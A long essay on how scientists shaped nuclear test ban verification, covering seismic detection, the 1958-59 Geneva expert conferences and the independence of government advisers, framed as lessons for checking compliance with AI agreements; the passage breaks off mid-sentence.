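# How scientist-led arms control research shaped verification, and what it implies for independent technical capacity on AI

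## Verification, test bans and the scientists who advised on them

Arms control verification is the process by which one party to an agreement judges whether another is keeping it. Scientists became involved in the late 1950s, when the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began to discuss a ban on nuclear test explosions and could not agree whether violations could be detected. The answer depended on the physics of explosions and on seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the ground. Governments asked scientists for advice, and scientists also offered it unasked, through private meetings with colleagues from the rival bloc and, in the 1980s, through privately run field experiments. Their work influenced treaties on nuclear tests and chemical weapons. People who want international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now study this history,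 because those agreements would also need somebody able to check compliance.

### Monitoring, judgement and enforcement

Specialists divide what is loosely called "verification" into monitoring, verification and enforcement. In the *Arms Control Today* article *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft defines monitoring as gathering data relevant to an obligation, and verification as political leaders' judgement on whether a party is complying. Enforcement is the other parties' response to a breach, such as sanctions, a complaint to the United Nations or withdrawal from the treaty. The people who do the monitoring usually have no say in the judgement. Inspectors under the treaties between Washington and Moscow may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because judging compliance may require information that a single site visit cannot provide.

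A dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was almost entirely about how to judge the evidence. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required each side to put its large early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, so that neither could use them to direct a defence of the whole country. In the early 1980s the United States spotted one under construction well inside the Soviet border. Nobody denied that the radar existed, but the Soviet government argued that its purpose was to track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, consider the radar's military value questionable. They also point out that the Reagan administration made its accusation public shortly after announcing a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the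 treaty, and that the accusation helped it answer the programme's critics. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance, but politics on both sides determined how long the dispute lasted.

Agreements between two powers leave enforcement to the powers themselves. Treaties with many members can set out a longer procedure, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has one of the most complete. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an account by an international movement of physicians against nuclear weapons, describes it article by article. A worldwide network of instruments supplies data. A state that suspects a test can ask for an explanation and then request an on-site inspection, in which international inspectors visit the place of the suspicious event. A council of 51 member states reviews what the inspectors find and decides whether to act. Penalties range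 from the loss of membership rights to a referral to the United Nations.

No verification arrangement catches every violation. From the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to detect any violation large enough to matter militarily, and to do so early enough to respond. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for the Reagan administration, told the US Senate in 1988 that a new missile treaty offered "high confidence, not perfect confidence". How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice, and much of the history of scientific advice on arms control is a dispute about it.

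### Rival states and civilian safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a different main task from the one the scientists in this history worked on. It applies safeguards, which are checks that a state is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, every member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful programme. The state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with measurements, samples, seals and camera footage. The method works best on declared material. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA spent the following years widening its access to undeclared sites, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*.

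Under test bans and missile treaties, rival military powers have to check each other on matters that both regard as secret. The United States and the Soviet Union each collected their own data and drew their own conclusions instead of giving that job to an outside body. A joint commission met in private to discuss complaints.

For a long time the data came from what diplomats call national technical means: satellites, seismic stations, aircraft that sample the air for radioactive debris, and other instruments a state can operate without entering the territory of the state it is watching. The two arms agreements of 1972, on missile defences and on long-range missiles, relied on these alone. On-site inspection was much harder to get. In the 1950s Soviet negotiators objected that inspections without a prior treaty commitment would help American espionage. The objection had some merit, since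 inspectors looking for a hidden test could look at other things too. The two powers first accepted a full system of inspections at each other's missile bases in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Four years later the rules for inspecting long-range missiles and bombers ran to 74 pages. Mayhew and colleagues note that by April 2026 the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals had expired, with nothing to replace it.

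Some later treaties, including the 1996 test ban, combine the two approaches. An international body gathers data and shares it with all members, who keep the right to judge it for themselves. Small countries benefit most from this, because few of them could analyse the raw data on their own.

### How an underground explosion makes seismic waves

A nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to hide because it spreads radioactive particles that drift across borders and sends out pressure waves that distant instruments record. A test deep enough underground can keep its radioactive products in the rock, leaving seismic waves as the main evidence.

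The explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward, and the push travels through the Earth's interior as a wave. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) compares this wave to the sound of a firecracker travelling through air. Seismologists call it the P-wave, from "primus", because it reaches a distant station before any other wave. If enough stations record its arrival time, an analyst can work out where it began.

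Earthquakes constantly produce P-waves too. On 19 September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion whose radioactive products stayed fully contained. It released energy equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, a yield of 1.7 kilotons. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves of comparable size. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles (400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales examined that record and found numerous signals of similar strength within the same 24 hours. A signal on one instrument means little until analysts have matched it with signals from the same event on other instruments.

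Much of the argument in later disputes depended on the difference between detection, which is noticing that an event happened, and identification, which is telling whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Identification is harder, and in 1958 experts accepted only one method for it. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so at some stations it should first move down. The method works poorly for weak events, because the first movement disappears into the constant background trembling of the ground and only the nearest stations record anything clear. Western experts also worried that at most of the stations, someone could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires.

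Later methods compare different waves from the same event. Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude, and each unit of magnitude represents a tenfold change in the amplitude of the recorded waves. They can calculate one magnitude from the P-wave and another from the slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface. When an earthquake and an explosion have the same P-wave magnitude, the explosion has the smaller surface-wave magnitude. In *CTBTO*, a handbook chapter on the network that monitors the 1996 treaty, Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) call this the most effective screening technique at the network's data centre. It too works less well for small events, because their surface waves are often too faint to measure.

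Magnitude is also not yield. An instrument thousands of kilometres away records waves, and somebody must then infer the size of the bomb. The usual formula has the form

m = *a* + *b* log *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are numbers that seismologists fit to explosions whose yield they already know. The trouble lies in *a*. Hard, wet rock passes on more of an explosion's energy than dry, loose ground does, and the rock deep beneath a test site can weaken the waves on their way out. The same bomb therefore gives different magnitudes in different places, and a formula from Nevada may mislead about Kazakhstan.

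These difficulties persist, but for much smaller explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. A US official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body that runs the monitoring network, had recorded two very small events in the area, twelve seconds apart. On 6 February 2026 it said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which CTBTO (2026) put at roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. Eleven days later it gave the same figure as the threshold for *identifying* an explosion. The two events were far below that threshold, and CTBTO (2026) concluded that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

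Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, adds that the detection threshold varies by region and is too high to catch a weapon-sized explosion in a large underground cavity, which muffles the signal. Seismologists call this form of evasion decoupling. Analysts can lower the threshold by comparing new records with the stored waveform of an earlier event in the same area, a method that was much less developed in 2020. China denies having tested. An inspection might have helped settle the matter, but the treaty that provides for one is not in force.

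### The agreements

Four treaties recur throughout this history.

| Agreement | What it prohibits | Means of checking | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | National technical means | In force since 1963 |
| 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty (United States and Soviet Union) | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means, with on-site measurement from 1990 | In force since 1990 |
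| 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | Developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons | Declarations, routine inspections and challenge inspections | In force since 1997 |
| 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Global monitoring network, with on-site inspections after entry into force | Not in force |

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the negotiators could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and because Western governments thought seismology too weak to verify a ban without them. This allowed testing to continue underground, and Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 such tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

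The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) would close the gap, but it has not taken effect. By its thirtieth anniversary, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It cannot take effect until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the CTBT, lists the nine that have not: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

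Although the treaty is not yet in force, its monitoring network operates provisionally, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified by February 2026. The network detected all six North Korean tests, the only nuclear explosions any state has acknowledged this century. Until the treaty takes effect, no state can request an on-site inspection, which CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2023) calls the "ultimate verification measure". For now the ban depends on states' restraint. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that late in 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. By the autumn of 2026 the United States had not done so. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) argues that the nuclear powers should meanwhile agree on voluntary transparency measures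 at their old test sites, an idea civil society experts proposed as early as 2005.

### Four kinds of scientist group

Scientists reached governments through four kinds of group. Advisers inside government were appointed and could see secret data. The best known sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, which President Eisenhower set up in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. National associations and academies, such as the Federation of American Scientists and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, brought together researchers from one country and varied in their independence from its government. Transnational meetings, most notably the Pugwash conferences, let scientists from rival states talk without formally representing anyone. Standing expert groups, such as a body of seismologists that met in Geneva from 1976, kept working on a verification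 system whether or not diplomats were negotiating a treaty. Many of the stations that monitor compliance with the 1996 treaty send their data in a format named after that Geneva group.

These groups overlapped. The same physicist might advise a president and attend Pugwash in the same year, and governments also convened experts for single occasions, most famously at Geneva in the summer of 1958. Scientists can estimate how small an explosion a monitoring network will identify, but whether that is good enough is a political question. Governments have repeatedly asked scientists in all these roles to answer it, a difficulty that Richards and Zavales trace back to the first American panel on a test ban.

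Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, yet a treaty banning those tests was almost thirty years away. Governments acted on some scientific advice within months and left other advice alone for decades. When did groups of scientists change what governments would accept, and what would a similar group need to do the same for AI?

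## What independence meant for government science advisers

A technical judgement is independent when the advisers who make it have the data and skill to reach it themselves, and can state it even when it goes against the interests of the people who pay or appoint them. An adviser can be independent without being neutral about the outcome. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who advised President Eisenhower, openly wanted a ban on nuclear tests. Yet in 1959 he presented to Soviet scientists a theory of how to hide a test in a large cavern, which was one of the strongest arguments against a ban. Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that Bethe defended the theory alongside Albert Latter, who had helped develop it and openly opposed a ban.

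Expertise alone does not make an adviser independent, since a skilled scientist may depend on somebody else for every measurement. An adviser can argue for a policy and still be independent, as long as they would report an unwelcome result. In practice, much depends on who pays the scientists, who holds the data and who may publish. No group that advised on a test ban in the late 1950s was in a strong position on all three.

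### Access to the president and to secret data

Eisenhower's science committee, led by James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the best access. Most members kept their jobs at universities and companies, so they could lose the president's favour without losing their livelihoods. Richards and Zavales count many members as opponents of the unlimited testing that the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which built and tested American bombs, wanted to continue. But the committee also supported military research. The first entry in its May 1959 list of main actions is a study it had suggested of the military use of electrons trapped in the Earth's magnetic field (President's Science Advisory Committee, 1959).

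Killian could reach the president without going through the departments. During the test ban negotiations, he sent Eisenhower a summary of the technical factors and warned in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower* that he had not coordinated his views with the State Department, the Defense Department or the AEC.

In January 1958 the government asked for a study of whether the United States could monitor a test ban and what each side would lose under one. Bethe chaired the panel, and the other ten people who signed its report came from the armed forces, the Pentagon, the AEC, its weapons laboratories or the CIA. Almost all the detection data came from a single Air Force office, AFOAT-1, which ran a secret ring of instruments around the Soviet Union. Lay sent the appendices to a handful of agencies (*Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, 1958). They list 48 Soviet tests, five of which the office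 had noticed only because its aircraft had filtered radioactive dust from the air. The office advised against revealing the network to other nations, partly because that would embarrass the small countries that hosted its stations. Scientists outside government therefore had no means of checking its estimates.

Historians, including Richards and Zavales, have usually written that the panel proposed 24 stations in the Soviet Union, which with mobile inspection teams could detect underground explosions of one or two kilotons, and that it judged the risks of a ban small and the political advantages large. The panel's March 1958 report to the National Security Council, since declassified in part, is more cautious and describes a more expensive system. Bethe's panel wanted about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, 43 of them seismic, at a cost of roughly $100 million to build and $30 million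 a year to run.

The 70 stations would almost certainly detect an underground explosion of one kiloton, but they could not identify it as an explosion. The panel expected about 2,500 earthquakes of at least that size each year in the two countries. The direction of the first ground movement would identify most of them as earthquakes, leaving about 300 that only on-site inspectors could identify. For events equivalent to five kilotons or more, that number fell to 35. The panel's CIA member thought far fewer stations would be enough, because the Soviet Union could be deterred even if detection was not certain. The panel could not agree on whether a ban would be a net military advantage, and Killian stressed in his covering letter that it had not addressed whether to stop testing.

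The President's Science Advisory Committee answered that question. Its members met in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April to discuss the report, and concluded that a ban would keep the United States technically ahead for at least several years, a lead it could not hold without one. The usual account seems to conflate the technical report with the committee's political recommendation. Opponents could easily treat them as one because Bethe belonged to both groups and the two documents came less than two weeks apart.

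Both documents rested on very little evidence about underground explosions. Rainier, the contained test of September 1957, was the only American one that gave the panel useful data. In *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, Brown and Bethe had to predict the signal from larger bombs with a rule borrowed from quarry blasts, in which the amplitude of the ground movement grew as the yield to the power 1.2. The energy in a wave grows with the square of its amplitude, so by this rule the seismic energy would grow much faster than the energy of the bomb. They pointed out that at about 100 kilotons the whole explosion would have to turn into seismic waves, which is impossible. Theory suggested a power of one half, which would keep the seismic share constant. The Air Force office still used the quarry rule to estimate how many earthquakes inspectors might confuse with explosions,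 and Brown and Bethe asked urgently for experiments to replace it.

### Teller, Lawrence and the charge of ignoring evasion

From the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence led the opposition to a test ban. Barth describes them as the centre of a politically influential minority of physicists. They had access to the same secrets as Bethe and had their own allies in the Defense Department and the AEC. In the late 1950s they promoted a "95% clean" hydrogen bomb, with negligible fallout, which would have removed the main public objection to testing. A bomb could approach that figure only if it exploded high in the atmosphere and was very large relative to the fission device that triggered it.

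Teller's laboratory, Livermore, needed tests. Bethe's panel warned that the weapons groups would "certainly deteriorate rapidly" if laboratory staff came to believe a ban was permanent. This interest does not show that Teller was wrong, and he made a serious argument that a cheat has the advantage over the police. But he also wrongly charged that the panel had completely ignored deliberate evasion. Harold Brown, who also worked at Livermore, wrote the appendix on concealment with Bethe. They estimated that a tester who chose soft ground or excavated a large cavity might make ten kilotons look like one, and that disguising 50 kilotons as five would be harder. Theorists at the RAND Corporation, prompted by Teller, later estimated that apparent yield could be reduced by a factor of up to 300.

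Because the appendix was secret, Bethe could not use it to defend himself. Richards and Zavales repeated the charge without correction as late as 1996. An adviser who may not publish the best data is at a disadvantage in a public argument, even when he is right.

Other officials had scientific advisers too. In May 1958 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, gave Secretary of State John Foster Dulles a report on test suspension by the commission's own advisory committee, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958). The Kennedy administration changed the arrangement in 1961. In *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21*, Fisk explained that the members of a new technical panel had taken part as individuals and not as representatives of their organisations. Eight of the fourteen had sat on Bethe's panel. Although members could now speak for themselves,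 most still worked for the same employers and used the same data.

### How outsiders corrected the 250-mile claim

People without secret data could sometimes correct those who had it. On 6 March 1958, the AEC published 250 miles as the greatest distance at which the Rainier nuclear test had been detected, and outsiders corrected the figure. The error mattered because a ban would be almost impossible to monitor if such tests could not be detected from farther away.

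According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests?* (1958), I. F. Stone, a journalist who published his own newsletter, did most of the work of disproving the AEC's claim. He followed up press reports that stations in Toronto and Rome had recorded the explosion. He then called the Coast and Geodetic Survey, the civilian agency that recorded American earthquakes, which gave him a list of stations in the United States and Canada that had definitely registered it. He asked the AEC to explain, and on 10 March the commission issued its correction, citing the record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales credit an outcry from scientists. Scientists did protest, but the federation issued its own statement ten days after the correction.

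Willard Libby, one of the commissioners, told Congress that the error was entirely inadvertent. The chairman of the committee questioning him recalled that AEC officials had mentioned the Alaskan record in a closed hearing in January. In *Meeting #1331, 5 February 58* (1958), notes on a commission meeting a month before the release, a commissioner complained that Senator Hubert Humphrey, who led the Senate's inquiry into disarmament, thought no country could test without others detecting every shot. The commissioners planned to brief Humphrey. The notes suggest a motive for understating the distance but do not prove intent.

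The Federation of American Scientists grew out of groups that Manhattan Project scientists formed after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Rotblat, 2001, *The Early Days of Pugwash*). Its members paid dues of a few dollars, and nobody in government had to approve what it published. Its statement of 20 March accused the AEC of giving complete information "only under the pressure of outside scrutiny" and urged the administration to take advice from scientists with no close ties to large government programmes.

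The federation could publish freely, but it had no instruments of its own. Stone's success depended on an agency that had no stake in weapons testing and was willing to share its records with a journalist. Most of the information Bethe's panel had used had no comparable public source. Outsiders could refute a claim about a single American explosion but could not say how well the Air Force detected Soviet ones.

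### What Pentagon money bought

In October 1958 new underground tests in Nevada gave results that made small explosions look harder to identify than experts meeting in Geneva that summer had assumed. Killian appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to see whether better techniques could make up the loss. Its twelve members included Bethe, the Defense Department's seismologist Carl Romney, and academic seismologists such as Frank Press. At a two-day meeting in January 1959 the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959) reviewed thirteen techniques and recommended four:

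- analysing surface waves;
- placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones;
- using about 100 seismometers instead of 10 at each manned post, to average out the background noise;
- lowering instruments into holes several thousand feet deep, where the ground is quieter.

The panel also wanted new instruments at existing stations around the world within a year, at American expense if necessary. Its final report in March proposed spending about $18 million a year on seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year. The government accepted the seismology budget, so support rose about 25-fold.

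Several of the panel's members were seismologists recommending more money for seismology, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their technical forecast still held up well. They conservatively estimated that surface waves would identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, and surface waves later became the basis of the best screening method.

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) ran the resulting programme, Project Vela, from 1959. As part of Vela, the Coast and Geodetic Survey built the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network, about 125 stations with identical instruments, most of them outside the United States. Before this, seismologists comparing records of one earthquake had to reconcile readings from different instruments, and the paper records rarely left the institution that made them. The network let researchers order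 copies of standard records from around the world. In the 1960s, these records provided much of the evidence for the theory of plate tectonics.

The Pentagon paid for most of this research and chose many of its problems. The Seismological Society of America credits Defense Department bodies with providing the technical basis for every American test ban negotiation from the start of Vela, and the department remained responsible for the research until 1994. The department also had purposes other than arms control. In 1960 officials planned to combine some of Vela's nuclear shots with experiments on weapons effects. The Soviet Union demanded safeguards against using the shots to develop weapons, and the United States postponed them when the two governments could not agree on safeguards.

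Some of the department's figures were also poor. In 1960 a study it sponsored estimated that installing 21 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union would cost between $1 billion and $5 billion. The plan included large airfields and the hire of icebreakers, and officials declared the study invalid within weeks. Two years earlier the Air Force office had estimated $100 million for 70 stations. The designs differed, but even the low end of the 1960 estimate was more than thirty times higher per station.

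University researchers were nevertheless able to contradict the Pentagon. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a seismologist who began with natural earthquakes recalls taking part in at least five congressional hearings, mostly in the 1980s, on how well the United States could monitor foreign tests. Much of the resistance came from people at DARPA, which had financed the field's growth. One interview is thin evidence, but the account fits how the money was spent. Vela supported people in universities, who did not need the Pentagon's permission to give an opinion, and gave them data that their opponents could also examine. On balance, the funding made it possible for researchers to disagree with the Pentagon, though it did not provide data from inside the Soviet Union, which private groups went to collect in the 1980s.

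### The cost of speaking in public

The Atomic Scientists' Association, founded in Britain in 1946, at first supported international control of nuclear energy. After the British government decided to build its own bomb, there was no formal censorship of the association, but its vice-presidents who were close to the establishment blocked almost any statement against nuclear weapons. Rotblat, its executive vice-president, judged that this left it unable to influence policy, and it dissolved in 1959.

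Members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences worked for the state, relied on it for data and needed its permission to travel, but they had prestige that ordinary officials lacked. Rotblat describes physicists such as Peter Kapitza and Igor Tamm as unafraid to contradict official policy and influential with the people who made it. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which relied on these men, so he had a motive to think well of them.

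His best evidence is an incident from 1960. Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat considered the congress a propaganda exercise, opposed the request and won. Topchiev, a Communist Party member, then thanked him privately, because he wanted Pugwash to keep its credibility in the West. Topchiev apparently could not have opposed the request himself. In the official technical talks with the Americans a year earlier, Soviet scientists had defended their government's position on every disputed point that Barth examines.

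American scientists faced pressure too. In 1958 the physicist W. Bruce Dayton was fighting in the Supreme Court for a passport that the State Department had refused him. The case was about whether officials could rely on secret information. The Federation of American Scientists supported him with money and a legal brief.

Members of the President's Science Advisory Committee could disagree with officials in private at little risk. Under President Nixon, some current and former members publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Richard Garwin, a physicist then on the committee, testified against the airliner in Congress. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, and most accounts treat the public dissent as a major reason. Congress created a new White House science office three years later.

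## What scientists could and could not settle at Geneva, 1958-1959

In 1958 the American and Soviet governments wanted experts from both blocs to agree, before diplomats began to negotiate a test ban, on a joint statement of what instruments could and could not detect. Experts met twice in Geneva to discuss underground tests. They agreed on a common report in August 1958, but the second meeting ended in December 1959 with three conflicting reports.

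### Eisenhower's argument and Khrushchev's reply

The Soviet Union finished a large series of tests in March 1958 and announced that it would stop testing if the other nuclear powers did the same. The United States was about to start a series of its own. Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a gimmick, but he needed an answer, and in two letters that April he proposed that technical experts meet first. In the second, which Barth quotes, he called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". His argument had three steps:

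1. Scientists from both sides who examine the same evidence can agree on what a monitoring system would detect.
2. Those facts will show whether anyone can police a ban.
3. With the facts settled, diplomats can conclude a treaty, and it can take effect soon after ratification.

Khrushchev replied that a ban was a political matter. He wrote that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed to stop testing, and that a study of controls would only cause delay. This position suited him, since the Soviet Union had just completed a test series and would have given up little by accepting a ban without inspectors. But he had found the weak point in the argument, because someone must first decide how large an explosion could go unidentified without mattering, and that depends on what a country would gain by cheating.

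Khrushchev accepted the talks on 9 May anyway. Richards and Zavales point out that the two governments read Eisenhower's sentence differently. Soviet officials saw the talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans meant them to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based partly on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved, shows that his administration had not thought the proposal through. The State Department drafted the second letter without consulting the Defense Department or the AEC. Dulles had considered Soviet acceptance extremely unlikely. In June he told reporters that the experts had "complete authority" to treat the question as purely scientific. He added that they might find a system imperfect but "good enough" to give a 75 percent chance of catching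 a cheat, though nobody told the experts what chance the United States would accept.

### The Conference of Experts

The conference opened on 1 July 1958 and lasted seven weeks. The Western scientists came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada, and the Eastern ones from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The US government had tried to balance its three delegates' views on a test ban. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who led the Western team, was regarded as neutral. Robert Bacher of the California Institute of Technology mildly favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who fell ill during the conference, opposed it. The Soviet chairman was a geophysicist, Yevgeni Fedorov. His delegation also included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he did much to determine the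 Eastern position. The US State Department, by contrast, sent three junior advisers.

The two sides argued for two days over whether a successful conference would commit governments to stop testing. The Soviet delegation gave way, and the scientists began reviewing detection methods one by one.

The scientists agreed most readily where they had plenty of data. Soviet scientists at first claimed that the pressure waves explosions send through the air could be detected at long range. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, which the Soviet side accepted with small changes. Scoville, who had sat on Bethe's panel and advised the Western team at Geneva, describes this in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* as the first real indication that the Soviet delegation would accept facts at odds with its position.

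The experts had only the Rainier test to draw on for underground explosions, as Bethe's panel had before them. The Americans relied on its records, while the Soviet scientists wanted to add theory and data from TNT explosions. The two sides compromised on conclusions considerably more optimistic than the Americans' first presentation.

Secrecy made the lack of data worse, because neither government would reveal how well its own detection network worked. Fedorov once tried to impress the conference by announcing that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in the American series then under way in the Pacific, of which the AEC had announced only 14. The Americans had attempted 32 shots, but two had failed, so they concluded that he must have obtained the list some other way, possibly from Soviet ships listening to American radio traffic.

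The experts then had to design a network, and they considered three versions. Its size depended mainly on how small an underground explosion it should identify.

| Design | Posts | Aim that fixed the spacing | Estimated performance underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, presented by Fedorov | 100-110 | Picking up pressure waves from explosions in the air | Identifies 5% of explosions at 1 kt, 50% at 5 kt and 90% at 20 kt (Western estimate) |
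| American calculation by Harold Brown and Richard Latter | About 650 | Recording the first ground movement at five posts, for explosions of 1 kt | Identifies 90% of explosions at 1 kt |
| British, presented by William Penney | 160-170 on land, plus about 10 ships | The same seismic method, for explosions of 5 kt | Recognises 90% of continental earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt, and few of those equivalent to 1 kt |

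Fedorov planned to fill the gaps in his network with existing earthquake stations. The Western delegation rejected this because the stations' records were too easy to falsify. The Americans insisted that their figure of 650 was an illustration, not a proposal, and Fedorov made clear that Moscow would never accept it. Penney presented his compromise on 5 August, and both sides adopted it on 11 August after unrecorded informal meetings.

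The threshold of five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, kept the network small enough for both governments. No seismological argument made it the right threshold, and it had military consequences. Bacher (1962), in *The Need for Detection*, explains that small nuclear devices were thought useful in some military operations and also mattered for developing larger weapons. He recalls that while the Americans were preparing, someone suggested fixing a threshold and leaving smaller explosions unrestricted. The suggestion raised too many non-technical problems, and the delegation left for Geneva without a threshold. After Penney's presentation, Fisk tried hard to get Washington to rule on whether the system was an acceptable risk. He did not get a ruling, so the scientists made the choice themselves.

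Fisk had also suggested that the report list all three networks with the strengths and weaknesses of each, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would sign only a report that recommended a single system. For the next three years diplomats negotiated on the basis of 170 to 180 posts.

Scoville thought the talks had undercut a suspicion many Americans brought to Geneva, that Moscow wanted a weak system so that it could test in secret. The Soviet delegation pressed for sensitivity down to one kiloton and eventually accepted three things it disliked: air sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 manned posts on Soviet territory, and the principle of on-site inspection. All the Western representatives he discussed this with had changed their minds. The concessions are good evidence that Moscow wanted an agreement, but the demand for sensitivity is weaker evidence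 because the Soviet network was too sparse to meet it.

### What the experts left open

Even with Penney's network, the experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, each equivalent to five kilotons or more, that only on-site inspectors could distinguish from explosions. The Western delegation wanted any unexplained signal above a given size to trigger an inspection automatically, while the Soviet delegation wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. The experts wrote only that the control organisation "can send an inspection group", which both sides could accept because it left the dispute open.

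The experts left other matters aside as political. Fedorov proposed one or two foreign controllers at each post and an order in which to build the posts, but the Western scientists refused to discuss either. The report gave the number of posts for each continent without naming countries. This helped the Americans, who had instructions to ensure that the network covered mainland China but not to mention it, because Washington did not recognise its government. The experts discussed several methods for detecting explosions above about 30 to 50 kilometres, where neither side offered any experience of detecting tests, but recommended none.

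In their closing communiqué, the scientists declared that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Jacobson and Stein suspect that most people overlooked the qualification. Whether a system was "effective" also depended on a standard, which no government had supplied. The day after the communiqué, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year from that date.

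### The Nevada tests of October 1958

Before the suspension began, the United States carried out Hardtack II, a series of 37 weapons and safety tests in Nevada. Of the several underground tests, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (about 20 kilotons) gave the most useful seismic records. From these, American seismologists concluded that a signal had to be three times as strong as the background noise, not twice as they had assumed, to show the direction of the first ground movement reliably. They also lowered their estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06.

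The lower magnitude mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so an explosion that makes weaker waves than expected must be distinguished from more natural events. On the new figures, Penney's network would identify events reliably only from about 20 kilotons. The estimated number of unidentified events equivalent to five kilotons or more rose at least tenfold, from 20–100 a year to 200–1,000.

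These figures were uncertain. The correction to Rainier was 0.19 of a magnitude unit, and the seismologists gave each of the two estimates an uncertainty of 0.4. The government scientists who briefed the American and British negotiators in late November regarded the new results as within experimental error, but reviewers in Washington later considered them more serious. Eisenhower was reportedly furious but decided that the government could not hide scientific facts. American negotiators gave the results to the Soviet delegation on 5 January 1959, and Soviet diplomats declined to consider them until November 1959.

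### Two formulas for the same explosions

The second meeting, Technical Working Group 2, ran from 25 November to 18 December 1959, again chaired by Fisk and Fedorov. Diplomats had needed three weeks to agree on its terms of reference. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet scientists' conduct that they had orders not to accept any finding that made detection look harder than in 1958. The Americans had been told to straighten out the technical situation, but this instruction concealed a division in Washington. Opponents of a complete ban could hope that the meeting would fail and so justify a narrower treaty, while supporters could hope that it would keep the talks alive.

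Much of the argument was about the relation between an explosion's magnitude *M* and its yield *Y* in kilotons. Romney, the Defense Department's seismologist, fitted the Nevada data with

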